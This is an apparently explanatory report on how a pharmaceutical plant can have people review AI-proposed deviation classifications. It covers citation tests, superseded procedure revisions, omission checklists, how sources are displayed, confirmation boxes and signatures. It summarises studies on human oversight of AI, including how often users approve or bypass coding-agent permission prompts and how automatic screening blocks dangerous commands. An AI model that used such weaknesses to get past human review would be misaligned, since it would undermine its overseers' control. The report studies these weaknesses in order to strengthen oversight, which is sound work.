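| Quotation | "A pressure loss of up to five minutes may be classed as minor" | "A pressure loss of up to ten minutes may be classed as minor" |
| Quotation found in the stored passage | Yes | Yes |
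| Passage supports the proposed class | In part: excludes minor, but does not decide between major and critical | Yes |
| Status in the document control system on 18 September | In force | Superseded on 4 September |

The record with the wrong class passes both tests. Its quotation is genuine, and the passage supports "minor" because six minutes is within ten. The correct record is flagged because clause 6.3 alone can't justify "major". A reviewer who used the flags to decide which records to check closely would examine the correct one and let the wrong one through.

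Only the last row shows that the revision has been superseded, and only if the software looks up the status in the system that controls the document. If it copied the status from the tool's own files, which still list revision 6 as current, that row would also read "In force". The lookup should run again when the reviewer signs. A proposal generated on 3 September and signed on 5 September would cite a revision that was current when the tool wrote the proposal but superseded by the time the proposal took effect.

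The record is also incomplete because the 10.0 millibar limit comes from another document, which needs its own citation. The reviewer needs to check that citation against the document's status at 03:14 on 17 September, not its status on the day of classification.

### Context, inference and conflict

A clause can be current and correctly quoted but still mislead on its own. For example, the heading above clause 6.3 might limit it to isolators that are not in use for filling. Suzuki's pipeline cuts documents into passages of at most 1,400 characters with a small overlap, which can separate a heading from its clause. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% and 6.4% of copied extracts in two systems had lost context they needed. Storing the section heading and opening words with every clause would prevent some of this. RegGuard joins distant passages, which could also help, but a joined passage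 no longer matches a single clause, so each part has to keep its own clause number for the citation.

The tool can cite the right sources and still reason wrongly from them. It might quote revision 7 correctly and cite the correct trace, but count only the minutes when pressure was below 9 millibar and conclude that the loss lasted four. A support test that looks only at clause 6.3 would pass this, because a four-minute loss may be minor. Splitting the proposal into a statement about the rule and a statement about the event, as the record above does, lets each be checked against its own source. Once the duration and the limit are both numbers, ordinary software can compare six minutes with five.

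Two documents in force may also conflict. The classification procedure might allow "minor" for a short pressure loss while the aseptic filling procedure makes any loss during filling "major". A citation to the first doesn't show that the second exists. Which one the model receives depends on the search, and Suzuki's pipeline passes on only the six best-matching passages. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary search results for the same questions, so two methods of selecting sources, run by one company, can differ a good deal. For deviations, the plant could list the documents that always apply, search each of them separately, and flag any conflict. A person, not the model, has to decide which document governs and then get one of them changed.

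### Finding what is missing

None of these tests can catch an omission, such as a proposal that never mentions clause 6.5 on open vials, because there is no statement to test. Finding omissions requires a separate check that every requirement has a corresponding statement.

Agnoli and colleagues measured both accuracy and completeness. For each health question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and which errors it should avoid, with a median of 12 entries per list. Graded against these lists, the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported its statements. That finding may not carry over to a quality system, because a web page can be wrong about medicine, whereas the current procedure is by definition right about what the plant allows. The low completeness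 score is more worrying for the plant because better sources would not fix it.

The remedy is a similar list made from the regulation or procedure itself. A person who knows the process goes through the source clause by clause and writes one row for each requirement. The tool must then fill every row with a quotation or "not found". For the pressure drop, one row would cover whether vials stood open, which the tool would have to answer from the batch record. If the tool finds nothing, the reviewer asks the shift leader. For extracting batch records, the rows can come from the EU documentation chapter's list of what a batch record contains. A checklist drawn from Part 211 would have included process validation, a requirement that Purolea's AI agent never mentioned.

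Suzuki's tests worked this way, with requirements taken from FDA guidance. "Cannot determine" was the result in 356 of the 776 assessments for blood glucose meters and 422 of the 516 for infusion pumps. The documents were public summaries, which leave out much of what manufacturers hold, so an empty row is a reason to look further and doesn't prove that anything is missing. Empty rows also make work for reviewers, who would soon dismiss a plant's checklist if it returned "not found" four times out of five, so the rows need to match documents that the tool can reach.

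A plant could also add rows for mistakes it has seen before, such as applying the limit for one room to another. About 30% of the entries in the physicians' lists described errors to avoid, and where a list anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

A model can fill in the rows, but a person should read them. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade answers against the lists, and it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. That is useful, but not a high standard. The models that Fox and colleagues tested missed most omissions even after listing the facts themselves. A checklist written by people at least removes the risk that a model's own list leaves out the same fact as the answer.

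A cruder test for extraction measures how much of the original reached the output. The batch-record tool by Agarwal and colleagues can reprocess a section when its coverage falls below a threshold. On the example document, the tool scored 100% for keeping cross-references intact but 67.65% for covering the references in the original. A reviewer can tell from a low coverage score that something is missing but not whether it matters.

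The checklist can go out of date, so whoever maintains it has to treat it as a controlled document, give it a revision number, and link each row to the revision of the regulation or procedure it is based on. If revision 7 had added clause 6.5 and the checklist still followed revision 6, it would have no row for the vials, and the reviewer could fill in every row without noticing the gap.

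## Showing sources so that reviewers use them

A complete citation record for the isolator deviation helps only if the reviewer reads it, which depends partly on how much work the screen requires. A plant can display a source in five common ways and can combine them.

The simplest way to show a source is to link to the whole procedure. A reviewer who follows the link sees clause 6.3 with its heading and the surrounding clauses, including clause 6.5 on open vials, but has to find the place first. The tool can instead put the retrieved passage beside the proposed class, which saves the search but omits the surrounding text. It can highlight the words it quoted, so that the reviewer quickly sees "up to five minutes". It can also colour each quotation by how closely it matches the stored text. Or a language model can write a few sentences on why the source supports the proposal, but then the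 reviewer is reading one AI output to check another.

### The full document, three passages or an AI statement

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of these displays. They recruited 162 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and gave each display to 54 of them. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI tool had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. The model's real answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too, such as Alberta for a study done in Scotland. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

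One group could open the full article as a PDF and search it. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The last group saw only a statement by a language model. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer and explain its view, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Despite this instruction, its statement sometimes contradicted a wrong answer.

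| Measure | Full PDF | Three passages | AI statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | About 74% | About 81% | About 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

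The two calculated rows follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Correct answers that people accept count equally towards accuracy and acceptance, so only wrong answers make the two figures differ. If people catch a share d of the wrong answers, accuracy minus acceptance is 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d), or 0.6d − 0.3. For the AI statement, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so d is about 0.41.

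Both aids saved time compared with the full PDF, with a Cohen's d of 0.62 for the passages and 0.98 for the AI statement. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the AI statement were much worse at judging the wrong answers (d = 1.18 against the PDF and 1.78 against the passages). They accepted nearly every answer, so they were right about almost all the correct ones, which offset their errors on the wrong ones in the overall average.

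The average would be even more misleading at the plant, where only 5% of proposals are wrong. If the calculated rates carried over to its 400 monthly proposals, reviewers would make the right call 95% of the time with AI statements, 90% with the full document and 84% with passages. But with AI statements they would let through 12 of the 20 wrong proposals, compared with 5 with the full document and 4 with passages. With passages they would wrongly reject about 60 correct proposals a month, compared with 35 with the full document. The real rates would surely differ, partly because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

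Irons and colleagues explain the result with older research on automation. In that research, software that gathers information usually helps people, while software that also recommends a decision makes them worse at noticing its mistakes. The study's trust ratings are consistent with this explanation. People trusted the AI statement no more than the passages or the article, but those who read the statement placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

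The full document may still be better for complicated checks. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers separated simple answers, such as a location, from lists and summaries. The display made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers. On lists and summaries, people with the PDF were more accurate than people with the AI statement (d = 0.57). They also scored higher than people with passages, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). People with passages rejected more of these answers, perhaps because three paragraphs often weren't enough to verify them. Checking that the procedure allows five minutes is simple, but checking that nothing else in it rules out "minor" is closer to checking a summary, and a few passages aren't enough to confirm it.

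The experiment shows little about whether reviewers will look at a source at all, because the researchers discarded judgements from people who hadn't opened the supporting information and replaced those who repeatedly skipped it. The planted errors were all false statements that the article contradicted, and none involved omissions or superseded sources.

### Separating explanations from sources

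Participants in the CSIRO experiment never saw an AI explanation and a source together. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the combination with 308 US adults. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people answered these questions correctly without help. An invented assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right on half of them. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable web sources, or with both.

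| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When Theta gave both sources and an explanation, people followed 76.9% of its wrong answers, almost as many as when it gave only an answer.

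For the plant, accepting a wrong "minor" is far worse than rejecting a correct one, so overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a display. A company that judged by overall accuracy could read these figures as an argument for explanations. The plant's tool is right 95% of the time, and when a tool is usually right, the display that makes people agree most often will produce the best overall accuracy.

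Some explanations did help. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One of Theta's put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, against 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, but it suggests that explanations are more useful when they contain figures that a reader can compare.

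Even when answers came with sources and no explanation, people followed about two thirds of the wrong ones. All the sources were real and most were accurate, which is better than a plant should expect. Onweller and colleagues tested citations and found that many cited pages do not support the specific facts beside them.

### How often people open the source

Sources help most if people open them, and in the Theta experiment most people didn't. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the task (2.11 minutes against 1.08, over right and wrong answers together). Since people chose whether to click,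 some of the difference may come from careful people clicking more. Opening a source often wasn't enough, as people who did so still answered incorrectly in 63% of the cases where Theta was wrong.

In everyday use, people click far less. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. The adults clicked on a source cited in Google's AI Overviews on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. The count covers only the first three sources on each page, so the true figure is probably a little higher. They clicked on ordinary search results on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study is observational, so the overviews may not have caused the whole difference, although it remained after the researchers controlled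 for query type.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, but did not mention the references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still gave most systems more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that asking people to evaluate an answer may not make them open its sources.

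*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers 489,283 exchanges from two public chat collections. The records do not include clicks, so Biswas and Lin looked at what users wrote next. When an answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. This rate cannot be compared directly with the 1% for clicks, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" has consulted only the system that made the claim, and a user who silently opened a document elsewhere counts as having accepted the answer.

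Biswas and Lin also found phrases such as "research shows" or "experts say" in 31.9% of the answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%. Their detector for such phrases was right about two thirds of the time in a small check, so the first figure is perhaps nearer 21%, which is still far above 1.33%. A deviation tool can likewise appear to cite a source by writing "in line with the approved classification procedure" without a link. The plant should configure the tool to link every mention of a procedure to the relevant clause.

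Quality reviewers probably open sources more often than web users, because checking is their job and they sign for the result, but how much more often is unknown. The plant needs to measure this carefully, since reviewers may behave differently in a trial. Before the Theta experiment, the same researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The participants opened sources 63.8% of the time when sources were available, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks and screens also differed, but part of the gap may well come from having a researcher watching.

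### Highlights and confidence colours

Highlighting can direct a reviewer's limited attention. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) reports an early workplace test. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture gave Accenture's business researchers drafts of company profiles written by ChatGPT and asked them to produce two executive summaries within 70 hours. The test had 140 participants, according to Fortune (2024). Some drafts had orange highlights on statements that might be untrue and a list in blue, below the text, of anything from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. Other drafts also had purple highlights on text that matched reliable information. A control group had no highlights.

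The control group missed more errors than the groups with error labels, 31% more in the first task and 10% more in the second. The labels had a larger effect on omissions. Participants found 17% of omissions without highlights, 54% with the error and omission labels, and 48% when purple highlights were added. The purple highlights therefore had no visible benefit, and people with all three colours took 43% longer than the control group on the first task and 61% longer on the second. People with only the error and omission labels took about as long as the control group.

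The labels were better than a real tool would produce, because people had helped to make them for a product that did not yet exist. The smaller effect on errors in the second task could mean that participants were getting used to the highlights, though the tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Participants' final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to the draft. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Renée Gosline, one of the researchers, as saying that people with highlights were no more likely than the others to report that they knew what errors to look for, which Gosline took as a sign of overconfidence.

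Later researchers have tried making the labels automatically. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a writing assistant that quotes from 162 documents about climate storytelling. Software scores each quotation against its source and underlines it in green for a score of 0.8 or more, yellow for 0.4 to 0.8, and red for anything lower. Clicking on a quotation opens the document at the quoted words. A plain version, used for comparison, had no underlines or clickable quotations, but both versions had numbered badges that opened the source. Twenty-six creative professionals, most with more than eight years of experience, edited scripts for 20 minutes with each version.

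Participants hovered over citations 21.35 times on average with coloured underlines and 3.46 times without them. This sixfold rise doesn't necessarily mean they checked much more, because 525 of the 555 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. The remaining 30 were on citation badges, about one per person, which is fewer than in the plain version. People opened source documents 2.58 times on average with underlines and 1.77 times without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.256). Only views shorter than 30 seconds rose significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. The clickable quotations and a three-dimensional map of the documents, which few people used, also differed between the versions, so the colours may not account for all of the rise in brief views.

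The colours do seem to have directed people to the quotations that needed checking. The 18 people who hovered over both low-scoring and high-scoring quotations averaged 3.24 hovers per low-scoring quotation and 0.86 per high-scoring one. The researchers then checked by hand all 84 quotations with a yellow or red underline and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source. They did not report a similar check of the 1,256 green ones or measure whether participants removed the bad quotations from their scripts.

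A green underline would be harmful in the pressure-drop example. The quotation from revision 6 is word for word, so it would score 1.0 and be underlined in green beside the wrong class. The colour shows only that the quoted words appear in the stored text, but a reviewer in a hurry could easily take it to mean that the proposal is right.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that people misread confidence scores in several ways. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the source. Several switched between meanings during one interview. One assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." With only eight participants, all under 30, the study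 can't establish how common each reading is, but it does show that a bare "85%" beside a proposed class would not mean the same thing to everyone.

Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting doubtful text reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but also made them reject more correct ones. The plant can probably accept some correct "minor" proposals being rejected.

### Trust is not checking

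A plant could mistake a vendor's evidence that reviewers trust a tool more when it cites its sources for evidence that they check its answers more, but trust can rise without more checking. In the Theta experiment, sources alone raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered one, so much of this added confidence came from just seeing the links. Some wrote that having sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said that they had gone against Theta because it gave none.

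Reported trust may not show how well people catch errors. In the Accenture study, highlights helped people find errors but had no significant effect on how far they said they trusted language models. In the climate-script study, underlines raised trust from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7, but the study did not measure whether people caught more errors. In the CSIRO experiment, trust was highest in the group that caught the fewest wrong answers.

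Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw chatbot answers with various confidence labels, source labels or neither. The labels slightly changed people's first impressions of the answer, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any of the labels would help a plant's reviewers find mistakes.

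Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and separated three things that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification. If people followed fewer wrong answers after seeing a source, researchers often inferred that they had checked the source, although they may only have become more suspicious. In quality work, a reviewer who rejects a proposal out of general suspicion has not compared it with revision 7, and will reject sound proposals for the same reason.

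The review also found that general warnings, such as a notice that the system can make mistakes, had weak and mixed effects. Source citations worked better, and so did descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail, though fewer studies had tested these descriptions.

### A screen for the pressure drop

For the isolator deviation, the plant should show clause 6.3 from the revision in force beside the proposed class, with its heading, the clauses on either side, and the words "up to five minutes" highlighted. The CSIRO experiment supports this, since showing passages saved time without making people accept more wrong answers. However, the participants were members of the public reading short news articles, and each wrong answer contradicted the text. At the plant, a passage from the wrong revision would not contradict a wrong class based on it, so the passage must also show its revision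 number and its status from the document control system in plain words, such as "Revision 7, in force since 4 September 2026". No experiment has tested that label.

The same screen should show the pressure trace as a graph with the 10.0 millibar limit drawn across it. Beside the graph, the tool can show two figures, six minutes measured and five minutes allowed, and leave out any paragraph arguing for the class. Both experiments on explanations found that people accept more wrong answers when the AI writes an argument for its answer, and the results for self-contradicting explanations suggest that figures are the part readers can use. If the company wants a written rationale in the record, the reviewer can write it, or the tool can show its own after the reviewer has decided.

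For a proposed "minor", the reviewer should also open the whole classification procedure, because clause 6.5 on open vials might lie outside the passage. One click should open the current revision at clause 6.3, as in the climate-script tool, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search. The case for the full document is weaker than the case for the passages. It rests on an exploratory result in which the PDF beat the passages by a margin that was not statistically significant, and on the fact that a person can't notice a clause that isn't on the screen. *VArify*, a tool for food scientists, had the same limit. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested it with six researchers and found that errors went unnoticed if the missing fact was in neither the retrieved evidence nor the researcher's own knowledge.

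Their design also shows the evidence before the answer, because five people who tried an ordinary chat screen had tended to fix on the answer first. The plant could do the same by putting the clause and the trace above the proposed class. This is a sensible guess at best, because the study had so few participants and no comparison group. But moving the class down the page takes little work, and reviewers can still scroll to it. Holding the class back until the reviewer has decided is a stronger measure, with drawbacks of its own.

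Colour should mark only problems, and each mark should name the problem, such as "quotation not found in revision 7", "superseded on 4 September" or "no entry for open vials". Accenture's staff found the most omissions when the screen labelled errors and omissions but did not mark text that was probably right, and they worked faster that way. In the climate-script study, people did look at flagged quotations. Neither study shows what happens to errors that carry no flag, and a reviewer who learns to rely on flags may read the rest less carefully. The plant should use flags to add checks, and reviewers should still read proposals that have no flags. The screen should not show green underlines or confidence percentages.

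Missing items need their own space on the screen, since there is no text to highlight. That space can show the procedure's checklist, with empty rows at the top. Omissions showed the largest gain in the Accenture experiment, from 17% found to 54%, but the people who helped to prepare those labels knew what was missing. A live tool will miss some omissions, as did the language models that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes, so the gain will probably be smaller in practice.

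The plant can describe the tool's known weaknesses beside the proposals they affect, instead of showing a banner that AI can make mistakes. For example, it might warn reviewers that the tool has cited superseded procedures in the first weeks after a revision. Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that specific descriptions of failure work better than general warnings. The plant needs to update these descriptions as the tool changes, or reviewers will look for errors it no longer makes.

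The plant's other uses need different screens. When the tool extracts batch data, most checks are simple comparisons, so an image of the original entry beside each extracted value should be enough for most fields, in line with the CSIRO result on simple answers. An operator who asks how long to rinse a vessel won't open a 40-page procedure while standing at the sink. For that question, the tool can show the current clause word for word instead of a generated answer. The operator then only has to check whether the clause covers that vessel.

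## Using confirmation boxes, attestations and signatures

A reviewer who has read clause 6.3 on a well-designed screen still has to accept or reject the proposed class, and quality software usually requires a confirmation step at that point. The most common steps only require the reviewer to agree. A dialog box shows the question "Are you sure you want to close this deviation as minor?" and two buttons. A tick box sits beside a statement such as "I have checked this against the current revision". With a typed attestation, the reviewer types out that statement, or at least a word like CONFIRM. With an electronic signature, reviewers prove who they are, usually with a password, and the software attaches their name to the record.

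A reviewer can complete any of these steps in seconds without opening a document, and even a careful reviewer can be wrong. At the example plant, the tool displayed clause 6.3 from revision 6, which allowed ten minutes. Someone who read the clause carefully and believed revision 6 was in force would tick the box in good faith. The software could look up the current revision and write "QP-114, revision 7" into the statement, so that an attentive reviewer might notice that the extract on the screen came from an older one.

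### What the rules ask of a signature

eCFR's *Part 11* (1997) sets the US rules for electronic records that companies keep under FDA regulations. A signed record must show, on screen and on any printout, the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the company must verify beforehand. The company also needs written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures. The stated purpose of these policies is to deter falsification rather than to make people read carefully.

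Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the EU version now in force, an electronic signature should have the same effect within the company as a handwritten one, stay linked to its record, and include the time and date. The signer doesn't have to record what the signature means. In a computerised system, only a Qualified Person, the expert legally responsible for certifying batches, may certify a batch for release, and must do so with an electronic signature. The 2025 consultation draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, has a much longer section on signatures.

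| | 21 CFR Part 11 | Annex 11 (2011) | Draft Annex 11 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature shows | Printed name, date and time, meaning | Date and time | Full name, username, date and time, with role and meaning where applicable |
| Proof of identity at signing | Two components, such as user ID and password; one is enough for later signatures in the same session | Not specified | Full re-authentication; password or biometrics alone for signatures in immediate sequence |
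| Link to the record | Nobody can cut or copy the signature onto another record by ordinary means | Permanent | Permanent, and a record that changes after signing must appear unsigned |
| Signer must open the source | No | No | No |

The rule on later changes would help the plant. Suppose the reviewer signs the "minor" classification on 18 September, and a week later the tool's owner loads revision 7 and reruns the proposals. If the new output overwrites anything in the signed record, the record should lose its signed status and need another review. This works only if the plant counts the proposal and its citations as part of the record. If the signature covers only the word "minor", the evidence behind it can change and the signature will still stand.

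The draft's rule on proof of identity makes it certain who signed, but it may also make it a little easier to separate signing from checking. A reviewer can sign with a password alone only when signatures follow one another immediately. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of the day's 20 proposals and signs each one straight away would probably have to log in fully 20 times, while a colleague who signs all 20 together at the end of the day would do so once.

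The rules on audit trails, the automatic logs of who did what in a system, could affect reviewers' behaviour more than the signature rules. The 2011 annex requires a documented reason for changing or deleting data relevant to GMP. Under the draft, software should prompt for that reason whenever a user replaces an old value with a new one. If the AI tool writes "minor" into the class field, a reviewer who corrects it to "major" has to explain why, but one who leaves it unchanged does not. The plant can avoid this imbalance by storing the tool's proposal in a separate field. The class field then starts empty, and the software can ask for a reason whichever class the reviewer chooses.

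The draft does ask for more than assent when someone acknowledges a critical alarm. The user confirms that they have seen the alarm and that appropriate action will follow, and should add a comment explaining why they acknowledged it. At the plant, a comment written at 03:20, such as "glove port reseated, pressure recovering", would later help whoever classifies the deviation. But an operator could also type "ok". Under the draft, periodic reviews of the alarm log should check whether appropriate action followed. The draft has no equivalent review for comments or statements that accompany an ordinary signature.

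### What an inspector can conclude

Each step leaves different evidence for an inspector.

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog box | Someone clicked a second time, if the software logs the click | That they read the question |
| Tick box | A particular user asserted the statement at a particular time | That the statement was true |
| Typed attestation | The user typed the words, or pasted them | That the statement was true |
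| Electronic signature | Who accepted responsibility for the record, when, and in what capacity | That the signer opened the source, or that the decision was right |
| Second signature | Two people accepted responsibility | That the second person checked independently |

A tick that the software requires before a reviewer can continue provides almost no information, because every finished record has one. The plant would learn more by having reviewers choose between two statements, such as "compared with the full procedure" and "compared with the extract only", provided they could choose the second without getting into trouble. Some would still claim a full comparison they hadn't made, but a month of honest answers would show where reviewers lacked time.

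An inspector can also test a specific statement more easily than "reviewed", which is hard to disprove. If a reviewer has attested to comparing a proposal with revision 7, and the document control system has no record of anyone opening that revision that day, the company probably has a false record as well as a missed check. This is a good reason to write attestations that describe what reviewers actually do. If a company copies a more ambitious statement from a template, its staff will sign something untrue at each review.

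A missing signature is often more informative than a completed one, because nobody in the company can claim that the quality unit approved a procedure it hasn't signed. Software can also keep the procedure out of use until the unit signs. This kind of block might have stopped Purolea from using its unreviewed specifications, although a quality unit that didn't know the rules could have signed them anyway.

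A second signature also doesn't show that the second person checked independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of medication checks in hospitals, reports that observers found nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. A hospital that counted signatures would have concluded that its double checking worked well, even though checks influenced by the first nurse did not significantly reduce medication errors.

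The nearest example from a quality system is the deviation classifier in Bhandari's column for Pharmaceutical Online, which underrated events at a packaging site. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable to the person who approved it. The error came to light in a periodic review that compared several months of results from each site. The approvals may well have been conscientious, but signing each record could not have revealed the pattern. The client responded by tightening change control, so using the tool at a new site first requires a formal change and an assessment.

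### What happens when the same prompt keeps appearing

The most detailed recent figures on assent prompts come from AI coding agents, programs that write and run code and, in their cautious settings, ask the user's permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Similarly, perfect reviewers at the example plant would accept 95% of the tool's proposals.

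Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on code in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, but it is consistent with habituation.

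Anthropic also ran the same commands through automatic screening software, which blocked 89% of them. People stopped only six commands that the software let through. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the software alone.

Anthropic published these results while it was replacing most permission requests with the screening software, so they support its own product decision. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. Quality reviewers have more at stake. Still, at a detection rate of 13.6%, the plant would catch about 3 of its 20 wrong proposals a month, compared with 6 at the 30% suggested earlier as a cautious planning figure. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

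The same users rejected 39% of the agent's work plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have found an error, so the two figures measure slightly different things. But a plan is a larger decision, it comes up less often, and the user has views about it. A plant might therefore do better to ask for one decision on a whole deviation than for a confirmation of each field.

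By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a permission prompt, and 62% had at some time bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again". A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Reviewers in a quality system can't switch off a signature requirement, but the software may let them sign in bulk at the end of the day, which is the nearest equivalent.

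Hospitals have used such prompts for longer. Prescribing software displays an alert when two drugs may interact or a patient may be allergic, and the prescriber can usually override it. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis, cites earlier findings that prescribers override most interaction alerts. For allergy and other medication alerts, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90%. It also describes how, after many false alarms, clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that are right. A prompt about every AI proposal works much like an alert that is nearly always false, because reviewers at the plant have nothing to find 19 times out of 20.

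However, an override may be correct, and habituation isn't inevitable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of clinicians tiring of the alerts. There were only 232 to 612 alerts a year across many specialties, and each concerned a particular patient's test result.

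Those clinicians also seem to have exercised judgement. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients recorded as having had such painkillers before, but only about 4% of the others, based on the published counts. They were less likely to override when the patient's genes slowed the drug's breakdown most (30% against 39%). Override rates ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. A single override rate for a hospital, or acceptance rate for a plant, does not show differences like these.

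How easily a user can dismiss an alert also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0% (517 out of 52,146). The hospital used the levels for different problems, so part of the gap may reflect how serious the problems were, and a mandatory alert presumably leaves the prescriber little choice. The result for reminders is the most relevant to confirmation boxes, because a tick box or an "Are you sure?" dialog is also easy to pass. The study recommends mandatory alerts for contraindications (drugs a patient must not take) and reminders only for low-risk problems.

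Earlier research on web browsers found that design and frequency affect how people respond to warnings. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. Later brain-scanning experiments by Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that the brain's visual response to a warning fell sharply the second time a person saw it, but fell more slowly when the warning's appearance kept changing. A plant could vary its prompts in the same way, but it would have to validate each version, and changing a prompt's appearance wouldn't give the reviewer anything more to check.

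Requiring several confirmations for each proposal makes the problem worse. If the plant's software required a dialog click, a tick and a signature for each of 400 proposals a month, a single reviewer would answer 1,200 prompts a month, or about 60 each working day. Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty after 50 prompts.

### Does signing make people more careful?

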